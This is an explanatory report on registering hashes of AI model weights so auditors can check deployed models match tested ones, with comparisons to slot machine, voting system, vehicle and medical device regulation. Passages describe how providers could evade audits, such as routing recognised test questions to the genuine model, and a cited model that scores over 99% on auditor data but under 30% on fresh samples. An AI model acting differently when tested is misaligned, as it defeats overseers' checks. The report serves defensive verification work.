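# Registering the identity of AI models for audits, regulation and treaty inspection

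## Hashes, commitments and the gap between the tested and the deployed model

Registering an AI model's identity means recording a short value, computed from the model's files, with a regulator, an independent evaluator or a treaty inspector. Anyone who later gains access to the deployed files can recompute the value and check whether they are the files the evaluator tested. This is needed because the same product name can refer to different sets of files.

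Those files mostly contain the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The weights and the program that runs the model together determine how it computes its outputs. Developers save the weights many times during and after training, and each fixed set they save is called a checkpoint. Several checkpoints can carry the same product name, either in succession or at the same time.

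In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests of machine reasoning, tested a preview of OpenAI's model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 75.7% within the test's ordinary cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the released version differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. The news site The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. Part of that drop may come from the amount of computing each setting allows, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the change of model. The same month, according to The Decoder, LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, complained that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

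Those two differences came to light without cryptography, because OpenAI confirmed the first and Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. A difference is harder to detect when the provider keeps quiet. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an auditor who correctly certifies one model while the provider deploys another, and users cannot tell. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists how to verify that the audited version is the deployed one as an open question. Providers may have mundane reasons for switching models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions providers who save money with a smaller or compressed model, and providers who reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

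### What a hash fixes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

Large models are usually stored in several files. If a model has three, its developer hashes each file, lists the three hashes in order with their file names, and then hashes the list. The registry needs to store only this last hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters (a real SHA-256 hash has 64).

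| | Original | After one bit flips in file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| File 2 | 90ab | e63d |
| File 3 | 3f52 | 3f52 |
| Hash over the list | d418 | 05bc |

The flipped bit changes the hash of file 2, and therefore the list and the hash over the list. An inspector who computes 05bc where the registry has d418 knows that something differs and can use the list to trace the difference to file 2. The inspector cannot tell from the hashes how much the difference matters. One flipped bit among a trillion weights may well leave every answer unchanged, but a retrained model with new abilities would produce the same kind of mismatch. The hash over the list also changes if the developer splits the same weights into four files instead of three. A registry therefore has to prescribe the file format and the order of the files along with the hash function.

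Even very large models are practical to hash. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a machine hashing a gigabyte per second can process in a little over half an hour. Several machines can also share the files. The registry entry is 32 bytes regardless of the model's size.

A registered hash is a simple kind of commitment, a published value that ties its owner to particular hidden data. The owner opens a commitment by showing the data, or by proving a fact about it, so that others can check it against the published value. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must be binding, meaning that the owner cannot open it to different data, and hiding, meaning that outsiders learn nothing about the data from the published value.

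A bare hash is binding, but it hides badly whenever an outsider can guess the data. Suppose a company registers a model as its own work, and the model is in fact an unaltered copy of one that anybody can download. A competitor downloads the dozen likeliest candidates, hashes each in the registry's format and finds the match. To prevent this the company draws a long random value r, keeps it secret, and publishes the hash of the data m and r together, which Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, write as

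c = Hash(m‖r).

Without r, the competitor cannot test a guess. An inspector who receives both m and r can still check the commitment, but a company that loses r can no longer open it. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on proving ownership of models, recommends including an unguessable value like r in a commitment that covers a checkpoint's hash. It also recommends an independent timestamp, since a commitment alone does not establish when it was made. When a developer has released the weights to everyone and a regulator does not need secrecy, the bare hash is more useful, because anyone who downloads the files can check them against it.

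### Three claims that a match might support

It is easy to slide from "the hashes match" to "the public is using the model that passed the test". That conclusion rests on three claims:

1. The tested model is the registered model.
2. The registered model is deployed, meaning that it answers users' requests.
3. Nothing else is deployed.

A hash alone supports only the claim that the tested model is the registered one, and only if the evaluator computes the hash from the files loaded for the test. An evaluator who tests the model through the developer's online interface sees its answers but not its files, and so cannot verify that a hash supplied by the developer belongs to the model being tested.

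To establish that the registered model is the one deployed, somebody has to connect the registered value to the running service. This is difficult because, as Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample*, a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name".

Ruling out other models is harder still, because confirming that one copy in service is genuine doesn't show what else is running. Cai and colleagues consider a provider who sends each request to the advertised model with some probability p and to a cheaper one otherwise. The registered model is deployed in that case, but it doesn't answer every request. A developer could also run an unregistered model on separate machines for selected customers or its own staff. To rule that out, a verifier needs to account for all the machines or all the answers, which a hash can't do.

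Hashes and commitments do not establish whether the test was any good. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that, with the same weights, reached over 99% accuracy on the auditor's data and less than 30% on fresh samples of the same kind.

### Four ways to check a deployment

Work on checking a deployment has two roles: the prover, whose model is in question, and the verifier, who checks it.

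The simplest method is to hash the weights again on site. An inspector at the data centre runs their own hashing software on the files in service and compares the result with the registry. No copy of the weights has to leave the building. But the result holds only for the machines the inspector examined and for the time of the visit. The inspector also has to check that the chips are using the hashed files, since an operator could keep the registered files on disk and load different ones into memory.

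Attestation leaves the hashing to hardware. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the operator should be unable to read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement, the attestation, about which software or data it has loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol in which the enclave hashes the weights that the provider loads, compares the hash with the one from the audit and stops if they differ. The user receives each answer with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. The verifier has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. The prototype ran on ordinary processors, where 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80 inside the enclave and $2.61 on the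 same number of processor cores without one, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip. Graphics chips with their own enclaves have a much lower overhead. Guo and colleagues cite about 20% on Nvidia's H100, though providers who use other makers' chips would have to rebuild their systems.

In re-execution, a verifier who has the registered weights reruns a sample of recorded requests and checks whether the answers match the recorded ones. Often they don't match exactly, even with the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a small calculation that comes to 0 on an Nvidia L40S chip and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that a system built for repeatability gave identical outputs in every run on one type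 of chip, but never when outputs from an A100 were compared with those from an H100.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results by fixing the chip type, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the number of simultaneous requests. This failed only for a few routines for compressed weights, in which the order of addition is truly random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) accepts small discrepancies instead. The provider and verifier share the random seed used to choose each token. Over 98% of tokens then match, and a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight can be detected almost every time within 300 tokens. Both methods require the verifier to have the weights or a trusted party to hold them in escrow.

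A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. It proves that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here the statement would be that a given answer to a given request came from the weights behind the registered commitment. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues quote 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and writing an answer takes roughly one pass per token. Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. For one run of a model with 70 billion weights, they proved 5 of 163 pieces in 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights, though their prototype does not yet hide the weights as a true zero-knowledge proof would. A proof of this kind also inherits any mistake made at registration. *Towards Verifiable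 AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that takes less computation and opens the committed weights only along a random path through the network, but it too assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct.

### How many answers to check

Nobody will re-run or prove every answer of a large service, so the verifier takes a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of answers comes from another model, and that the verifier has a perfect test. Each random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one substituted answer is therefore

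1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of catching at least one substitution is about 95%. If the provider substitutes only one answer in a thousand, the same 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching it, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly k = 3/f checks. This doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 300 checks are as effective for a service with a billion answers a day as for one with a million.

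The formula assumes that the prover cannot tell which answers the verifier will check. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could evade the check by recognising well-known test questions, sending those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. The verifier can prevent this by sampling from ordinary traffic after the provider has sent its answers, or by sending test requests that look like ordinary ones.

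A perfect test is also a strong assumption. If the test catches a substituted answer only with probability d, then f·d replaces f. Guo and colleagues give an example where the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches only 1% of the substituted answers, with no false alarms; about 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the provider. False alarms are a harder problem, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has the same 95% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 300. A rule that convicts a provider after one flag would therefore convict almost every honest provider checked that many times.

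Karvonen and colleagues address this by summing scores over many tokens and calibrating the threshold on honest runs. *API-TAIL* (2026) does something similar for an auditor who has the claimed model's weights but gets only text from the provider. It counts answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give and flags the provider when the count exceeds what honest providers produce. With 200 requests and 10% of answers substituted, a perfect test would almost certainly detect the substitution. *API-TAIL* detected the main substitutes in its four test settings between 33% and 100% of the time, but never detected one older release of the same model under providers' default settings.

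I would not rely on sampling at all to catch rare but important substitutions. Guo and colleagues consider a provider who cheats to save money and must cheat on a good share of requests to make it worthwhile.

A provider that sends one request in a million to a hidden model to benefit one favoured customer has a 99.97% chance of evading detection in 300 checks.

### Identical bytes and identical behaviour

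Ordinary engineering can change a model's bytes while barely changing its behaviour. Compression, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits, so every file gets a new hash. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of compressed models from that of the originals, and the classifiers did no better than chance. But compression can also lower performance. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, a Llama model compressed to four bits per weight scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model, though this was partly due to a difference in how much text each could take in. Their enclave can attest that a compressed copy derives from a registered original, but only a new test can establish how the copy behaves.

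A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay identical. Providers put standing instructions (a system prompt) before the user's request, filter inputs and outputs, and adjust how the model picks tokens. From outside, a change to any of these can look like a change of model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit for substituted models flagged 78% of trials with a different model and 61% of trials with the same model at a different reasoning effort. Faults have similar effects. A hash of the weights would not have caught a bug in Anthropic's serving software that Karvonen and colleagues describe. For weeks, the bug kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts.

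Lim and Yong therefore want a registry entry to cover the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the rules for picking tokens and the software version. An entry that covers more goes out of date more often. Reuel and colleagues point out that a service such as ChatGPT consists of several models and filters that keep changing, possibly faster than auditors can repeat their audits.

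## Gambling and voting machines: approval of an exact software build

Regulators of gambling and voting machines approve exact versions of a program, and inspectors can then check whether installed copies match the approved version. A slot machine's program determines how often players win, so a small change to it can be worth a lot of money to whoever makes the change. Players are unlikely to notice.

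### From the laboratory to the approved list

Private laboratories do much of the testing. One of them, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), publishes GLI-11, a standard for slot machines and similar devices, which regulators can adopt in whole or in part. GLI still lists version 3.0, released in September 2016 (GLI, 2016), as current. Nevada has its own rules. Its Gaming Control Board examines machines, and its Gaming Commission adopts the regulations and decides some of the approvals.

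The laboratory closely examines the random number generator, the part of the program that supplies chance. GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements* (2016), an edition since replaced, prescribes a review of the generator's source code, a statistical analysis of its output and a verification of the software. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires every wager to have a mathematically demonstrable payout of at least 75% and prohibits a machine from changing how it works based on how much money it has actually kept.

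A hypothetical game costs one credit, pays 500 credits with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and pays 3 credits with a chance of 1 in 10. It returns 0.5 + 0.3 = 80% of the money wagered. If someone changes the 500-credit prize to 400, the return falls to 70%, which is illegal in Nevada. A player would need thousands of games to suspect anything, but an inspector who compares the program with the approved copy would find the change at once.

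For that comparison, the laboratory computes a short value from the program's files, known in the trade as a signature. The term covers proper hashes and some much weaker values. The National Indian Gaming Commission (NIGC), the federal agency that oversees tribal casinos, lists CRC-16 alongside SHA-256 and the older hash functions SHA-1 and MD5 in its training slides, *System Verification* (2017). CRC-16 is designed to catch accidental damage. It has only 65,536 possible values, and anyone who can add a few bytes to an altered program can make its CRC-16 value match the original's. GLI-11 accepts a simple checksum for programs on EPROMs, an older kind of memory chip, though it recommends a CRC of at least 16 bits. For other storage, it requires a hash of at least 128 bits.

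A minimum length doesn't guarantee a good hash function. MD5 produces 128 bits, yet cryptographers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash since 2004. Because the manufacturer writes the file that the laboratory hashes, a dishonest one could prepare two programs with the same MD5 hash, submit the fair one and install the other. A thief altering somebody else's program has a much harder task, since he must match an existing hash. An AI developer that registers its own weights is in the manufacturer's position, so an AI registry should specify a hash function for which nobody can construct two files with the same hash.

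In Nevada only a licensed manufacturer can apply for approval. The Board may ask for up to two working machines, take them apart and destroy components. Its laboratory then writes a report explaining how the machine works, without recommending whether to approve it. Within 15 business days the manufacturer must correct or accept the explanation and certify it under penalty of perjury. The Board's Chair can later revoke the approval if the machine doesn't work as the manufacturer certified. The Chair can also order a trial of up to 180 days in a casino, during which the manufacturer may not modify the machine without written permission. Since July 2024, according to the legal news site JD Supra, the Board has relied as far as it can on certification results from private laboratories registered with the state.

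Nevada has a list of approved gambling devices, and anyone who operates an unapproved one faces disciplinary action (Nevada Revised Statutes, *Nevada § 463.305*, 2026). Regulation 14 ties each machine to an approval by requiring a permanent serial number and a record, kept by the manufacturer or distributor, of who received the machine, when, and under which approval number.

### Reading the installed program

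The first check in GLI-11 is one the machine performs on itself, verifying its critical programs before play and after every processor reset. If a program fails, the machine stops, accepts no more credits and sets off an alarm or a warning light. It stays out of service until the program passes or someone repairs or replaces the storage. This catches damage and clumsy tampering, but a person who can replace the game program may be able to replace the self-check too.

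GLI therefore also requires an external check that inspectors can carry out in the field. The most direct method is to remove the storage device and hash its contents on another computer. A manufacturer can instead provide a port for an external checking device, or a third-party checking application, which may be embedded in the game software. The laboratory must evaluate the method before it approves the machine.

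The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires manufacturers to support a port that lets a state agent check the program without opening the locked compartment or removing the circuit board. Whichever method inspectors use, they compare the result with the signature on the laboratory's certification letter. NIGC's *IT-112 System Verification and Authentication Participant Guide* (2018) tells inspectors to use the same tools that produced the original signature.

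The convenience of the port has a price, because the inspector is now asking the suspect machine about itself. A machine with an altered program could store the approved hash and display it on request. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2016), which were in force until March 2026, dealt with this by letting the inspector choose a key. The machine had to mix the key into the hash, so it couldn't know the right answer beforehand. HMAC, the method that Nevada gave as an example, computes

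answer = Hash(k₂‖Hash(k₁‖m)),

where m is the program and k₁ and k₂ are two values derived from the inspector's key.

The key has to come before the program in the calculation, so that a machine needs the whole program to answer each new key. Functions such as SHA-1 work through a file from beginning to end, carrying forward a small intermediate result. If the key came last, a cheating machine could store the intermediate result for the approved program, delete the program, and still finish the calculation for any key. With the key first, two programs that a manufacturer has built to share a plain MD5 hash will also almost certainly give different answers, because the inspector chooses the key after the manufacturer has built them.

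The inspector needs to know the right answer, and a registry of plain hashes can't supply it. Either someone with a copy of the approved program repeats the calculation with the same key, or the laboratory prepares a stock of secret keys and their answers while it has the program, and inspectors use each pair once. An AI evaluator could prepare such pairs during a test and then return the weights. A thousand pairs at 64 bytes each would take up 64 kilobytes.

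Even a correct answer to a fresh key shows only that the machine has the approved program somewhere. It could run a different program and use the approved copy only to answer inspectors. The 2016 standards therefore required the machine to search the unused parts of its alterable storage for programs that shouldn't be there, and manufacturers had to fill the unused space on read-only chips with zeros. The standards also required the routine that extracted the verification data to be on a read-only chip. GLI-11 includes a similar search of alterable storage and a log of at least the last ten changes to it. These rules are meant to check that nothing else is deployed. They are practical because a slot machine is a closed cabinet with a modest amount of storage. Nevada allowed 20 minutes to check everything in it, including graphics.

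Any new animation changes the hash of a game's files, which could have caused a lot of needless approval work. Nevada avoids this by dividing the software. Regulation 14 defines the "control program" as everything that affects wins and losses, from the random numbers to the payment of winnings, and the Chair must approve any change to it in advance. New artwork or sound needs no such approval unless players depend on it to understand the game. The 2016 check likewise had one stage for the control program and another for all the files. A language model's weights are harder to divide this way, because no part of them is known to have no effect on the model's behavior.

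The Nevada Gaming Control Board replaced the 2016 rules on 13 March 2026, according to its *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026). Its *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) still requires machines to verify the integrity of their control programs. Play must stop if someone removes the storage that holds these programs, and only an attendant can clear the error.

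### The trusted build of a voting system

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002 to set standards for voting systems and to provide for their testing and certification, according to the EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026). The EAC accredits voting system test laboratories (VSTLs). Its standards are the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. *Declaration of Mark A Robbins*, a court filing that the EAC has published, states that no state or local jurisdiction has to adopt any part of them.

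The latest version of the guidelines that the EAC has adopted is 2.0, and version 2.1 is under review. But the ES&S voting systems in use today are certified to version 1.0, according to the manufacturer's *VVSG FAQ*. An official who verified the software on one of these systems would learn that it was the certified software, but would also need to know which version of the guidelines the laboratory had tested it against.

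Examiners read source code, but the machine runs executable files, which a program called a compiler produces from that code. If the manufacturer compiled the code alone, the examiners couldn't be sure that the executable came from the code they had read. In a trusted build, technicians compile the reviewed code in front of witnesses. According to the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023), the laboratory must then deliver the source code and its file signatures, the executable code and a detailed description of the computer setup to the EAC's repository before final certification.

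An inspector needs only the deposited hashes of the executable files to check whether a machine has the certified software. Someone who doubts the build itself can repeat it using the deposited source code and setup description, then check whether it produces the same executable. This works only if the manufacturer has made the build repeatable, because compilers often insert dates or other details that differ each time.

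A tampered compiler could also add something that is not in the source code. *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies*, from VotingWorks, another maker of voting systems, describes how the company checks all the outside tools in its build against known hashes, checksums or digital signatures. The check can establish that VotingWorks has the same compiler as everyone else, but the company still has to trust the publisher that the compiler is sound.

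AI models have no close equivalent of the trusted build. Training takes weeks or months and costs so much that a developer is unlikely to repeat it for a regulator. An evaluator does not need a trusted build if the evaluation consists only of running the finished weights, because the files that pass the test are the files to register. But a regulator that wants to rely on the developer's report of the training data has no trusted build to link that data to the weights.

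When voting machines arrive from the manufacturer, an election office can hash the installed files and compare them with the stored reference values before it accepts the delivery. It can repeat this check after a repair or before an election. Every election has its own contests and candidates, so some files will always be new, and no laboratory could have certified them in advance. The office has to check these files another way, such as by running marked test ballots through the machine and comparing its totals with the expected ones. An AI provider's system prompt raises the same problem.

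Certified systems also need small changes. The EAC handles these through engineering change orders, which cover work such as security patches and the replacement of commercial hardware that has reached the end of its life. In January 2026, for example, the EAC approved a minor change order for ClearVote 2.5. Replacing a hard disk with one of a different make needn't alter any reference hash, but a security patch does. An inspector who hasn't received the new values will report a mismatch on a correctly patched machine and, worse, will pass an unpatched one.

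When a voting system is no longer in use anywhere and its manufacturer no longer supports it, the EAC moves it from the active list to a historical archive. Someone investigating a past election can therefore still find out what the EAC had certified. An AI registry would need the same kind of archive, because a complaint about a model's answer may come months after the provider has withdrawn the model.

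### Who controls the checking tool

An inspector who uses a program to check that software matches the approved build is trusting whoever wrote that program. In both industries, that is often someone with a stake in the result. Under the EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0*, an older edition of its rules, the manufacturer had to take care of "the creation of system identification tools" before it could receive a certificate. Officials who used such a tool were relying on the manufacturer's own software to check that its voting software was genuine.

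A tool like this can wrongly report success even when everyone is honest. Suppose a script compares each installed file with a reference list and reports success if it finds no differences. If someone copies the list wrongly and leaves it empty, the script will find no differences and every machine will pass. The error can go unnoticed for years, since nearly all the machines are in order. Officials can guard against it by testing the tool on cases that should fail: a file with a changed byte, a missing file, and a file that isn't on the list. It also helps if officials run the check themselves, with reference values obtained directly from the laboratory or the certifying agency.

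In gambling, the laboratory that tests a machine may also supply the tool for checking its software. The NIGC training slides present Verify+, an application GLI developed for computing signatures. GLI thus tests the machine, certifies the program and has written a tool that others use to check the installed copy. The port that Missouri requires follows the Game Authentication Terminal standard. GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) attributes this standard to the Gaming Standards Association, whose members include GLI, most manufacturers and some regulators.

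GLI has its own reason to catch altered programs, since its reputation depends on its certificates. But if a fault in its software affects both the original signature and the later check, the two will still match, though both are wrong. The advice to use the same tool as the laboratory makes such an error harder to find. Inspectors presumably need that advice because tools differ in how they order or combine files. If the registry publishes the exact format and uses a public hash function, any competent programmer can write a second tool, and inspectors can compare the results.

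A regulator that builds its own tool depends on its own staff instead of the manufacturer or the laboratory. An employee who maintains the tool could make it accept one extra program, and an employee who maintains the reference list could add a false entry. No check of the casino's machines would reveal either. The regulator can make this harder by giving the two jobs to different people and having outsiders test the tool. Where secrecy isn't needed, it can also publish the reference hashes, so that the manufacturer and the laboratory would notice a false one.

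None of this helps against a program that was rigged before its approval. If a programmer hides a winning sequence of button presses in the game and the laboratory misses it, every later inspection will correctly find that the machine has the approved program. Examiners look for such tricks only when they review the source code. The equivalent review of an AI model is much weaker, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way an examiner reads code.

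### What carries over to hosted AI

Access is a bigger obstacle than size to verifying an AI model. Hashing a trillion weights takes about half an hour, not much longer than the 20 minutes that Nevada allowed for a slot machine. But a casino inspector can open the machine that the customer uses, while a person who uses a hosted model doesn't know which of a provider's thousands of chips produced the answers.

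The machines in a casino are also easy to count. Each has a serial number and a delivery record, so an inspector can identify an unapproved machine without cryptography, and only has to search inside the cabinet for hidden programs. A data centre, by contrast, has ample room for a spare copy of the registered weights, which a provider could use to answer every keyed check. To inspect as thoroughly as the casino inspector, an AI inspector would first need a complete list of the machines that serve the model.

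Gambling regulators have faced a version of this problem because some games now run partly or wholly on servers. Nevada responded by requiring, under Regulation 14, that the core components of an online gambling system, including the servers that run the games, be in Nevada unless the Chair permits otherwise. The state's 2026 technical standards require casinos to keep the server side of networked games in a secure area with limited access. An authorised remote user may add or replace control programs there, but the system must log the time of each remote access and the programs transferred or changed. It must also authenticate a new program before unpacking it.

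An AI regulator could ask for a similar log of every set of weights that a provider loads, and compare it with the registry. The log would come from the provider's own systems, so it would be better evidence if inspectors could check it against the machines during unannounced visits. Nevada can insist on local servers because it licenses everyone who offers gambling there. A government whose citizens use a model hosted abroad would need the host country's cooperation to send inspectors.

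Frequent changes are harder to accommodate. Nevada's system works because a manufacturer can wait for permission before it alters a game. An AI provider that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model shouldn't have to wait for a laboratory to test the fix. Regulation 14 has an emergency provision worth copying. The Chair can orally approve a change to prevent cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer files the written request within 15 days. An AI provider could likewise install an urgent fix, register the new hash the same day and have the new version tested afterwards. If it did this every week, the evaluators would always be behind. Regulators of other products have tried to solve this problem by approving some planned changes in advance.

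A match also means less for an AI model than for a slot machine. A laboratory can calculate the payout of an approved slot machine program, and an identical copy has the same payout in every casino. An evaluator of an AI model has only observed its answers to a finite set of questions. An identical copy will have the same weaknesses as the tested model, including any that the evaluator didn't find.

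## Vehicles, medical devices and measuring instruments: approval of a declared software version

Casino regulators approve an exact build, but regulators of cars, medical devices and measuring instruments give manufacturers more room to change approved software. The manufacturer declares the product's software version, usually as a number the product can display, and the rules determine which changes need new approval. A version number is easier to read than a hash but is weaker evidence, because the manufacturer assigns it and nobody can recompute it from the files.

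### Vehicles: one identifier for each approval

A car needs separate approvals for its brakes, steering and many other systems, each under its own UN regulation. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to these systems. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021) and applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

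The regulation's identifier is the RXSWIN, short for "RX Software Identification Number", where X is the number of the regulation concerned. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so a car's steering software has R79SWIN. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an online copy of the text, defines the RXSWIN as an identifier that the manufacturer chooses to represent the software relevant to approval under Regulation X. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of all the relevant software versions before and after every update. The register must also include data for checking the files, such as checksums or hashes.

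The RXSWIN has to change only when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Here is an invented register for one car's steering, with shortened hashes.

| Change | Software version | Hash | R79SWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original approval | 4.1 | 6f2a | R79-001 |
| Clearer fault message | 4.2 | b81c | R79-001 |
| Steering assistance at higher speeds | 5.0 | 09de | R79-002 |

The new fault message changes the files but nothing that the authority approved, so the R79SWIN stays the same. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore have different steering software.

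An inspector reads the RXSWIN through the OBD port, the standard socket for diagnostic equipment, and compares it with the one on the approval. If a car doesn't store RXSWINs, its manufacturer must declare the software versions and the matching approvals to the authority, and renew the declaration whenever a version changes. The inspector reads that car's version numbers through the same port. The regulation doesn't require the port to supply a hash in either case. An inspector who suspects that a car reports the right number but runs the wrong software has to get the hashes from the manufacturer and find another way to read the files.

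Manufacturers must protect the identifiers against unauthorised changes. They choose the means and describe them to the authority in confidence. A common method is to build control units that accept only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. This stops a garage from installing altered software, but not the manufacturer, which holds the signing key.

The manufacturer must also make the first assessment of whether an update affects any approved system and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and must record whether it sought approval. The authority checks that the manufacturer has sound procedures for this, tests a sample vehicle, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* and says that its staff interview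 the people involved. Auditing procedures takes far less work than examining every update, but if a manufacturer wrongly classes an update as harmless, the authority may never look at it.

Countries that apply the regulation rely on each other's approvals, and they have had trouble over access to information. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asks whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the manufacturer's register. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the manufacturer's update procedures and another had approved the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), this made both assessment and enforcement harder. Countries that shared an AI registry would face the same problem if a provider registered its model in one country and served users in all of them.

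Regulators are also still extending the identifier to more rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, a UN working party considered a proposal in September 2026 to add software identification to the regulations it oversees. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), the carmakers' association OICA had doubted in February that adding RXSWIN provisions to every regulation was worthwhile, and warned that doing so could create circular references with Regulation 156.

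### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the manufacturer of a device cleared through its common 510(k) route to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or before a major change to the intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 applies this rule to software. A security patch with no other effect on the device generally needs no new submission, and neither does a fix that only restores the cleared specification. A change that creates a new risk of serious harm, or that significantly affects clinical performance, generally needs one. The manufacturer decides whether a submission is needed and documents its reasons.

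Most devices also have a unique device identifier, or UDI. Its fixed part, the device identifier, identifies the company and the model. Its variable part, the production identifier, can include a serial number, a batch number or a date. Software that a hospital downloads has no packaging on which to print the UDI, so federal labelling rules require the software to display it at start-up or through a menu command such as "About". The rules also require the production identifier to include the software's version number.

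The company must assign a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model, but it also decides what counts as the same model. Retrained weights could therefore keep the old device identifier and get only a new version number, so a hospital investigating a missed diagnosis needs to have recorded the whole UDI. Even the whole UDI can't reveal that someone installed the wrong file under the right number, because it isn't computed from the weights.

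Retraining fits badly with a rule that requires a new submission for each significant change. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make the pre-authorised changes without another marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. It covers AI in general, while the draft covered only machine learning, but the types of change and the required parts of a plan are much the same (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

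A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and deliver the update. It also sets the results that a new version must achieve. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, and the manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself.

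A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults. Its plan allows the company to retrain it on new scans, provided that the network design stays the same and three radiologists label each scan. The company must test every new version on 1,000 scans kept out of training, 400 of which show bleeding. Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the program flags, and specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it clears. The company may release a version only if the 95% confidence interval for each measure lies entirely above 90%.

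The first retrained version finds 378 of the 400 bleeds (94.5%), and the lower end of the interval is about 92%. It correctly reports no bleed in 561 of the other 600 scans (93.5%), with a lower end a little above 91%. The company can release the version without asking the FDA. It files the results, and the "About" screen shows a new version number.

The second retrained version finds 368 bleeds, or 92%, but the interval starts at about 89%, so the company can't release this version under the plan. Later the company retrains the program on children's scans, and it finds 99% of the bleeds in them. The company can't release this version under the plan either, because the FDA cleared the program for adults, so it needs a new clearance. If the company had kept to adults but replaced the three radiologists with automatic labelling, it would have departed from the protocol and would have had to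 decide under the ordinary rules whether the change needed a new submission.

Frequent retraining creates a statistical problem for such a plan. Suppose the company keeps producing versions with a true sensitivity of exactly 90%. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the company tries 17 versions in a year and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975^17, or about 35%. Reusing the same 1,000 scans creates a different risk, because the developers learn which changes improve the score on those scans. A sensible plan would limit the number of attempts, or at least require the company to report the failed versions along with the one that passed.

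### Measuring instruments: the part that the law covers

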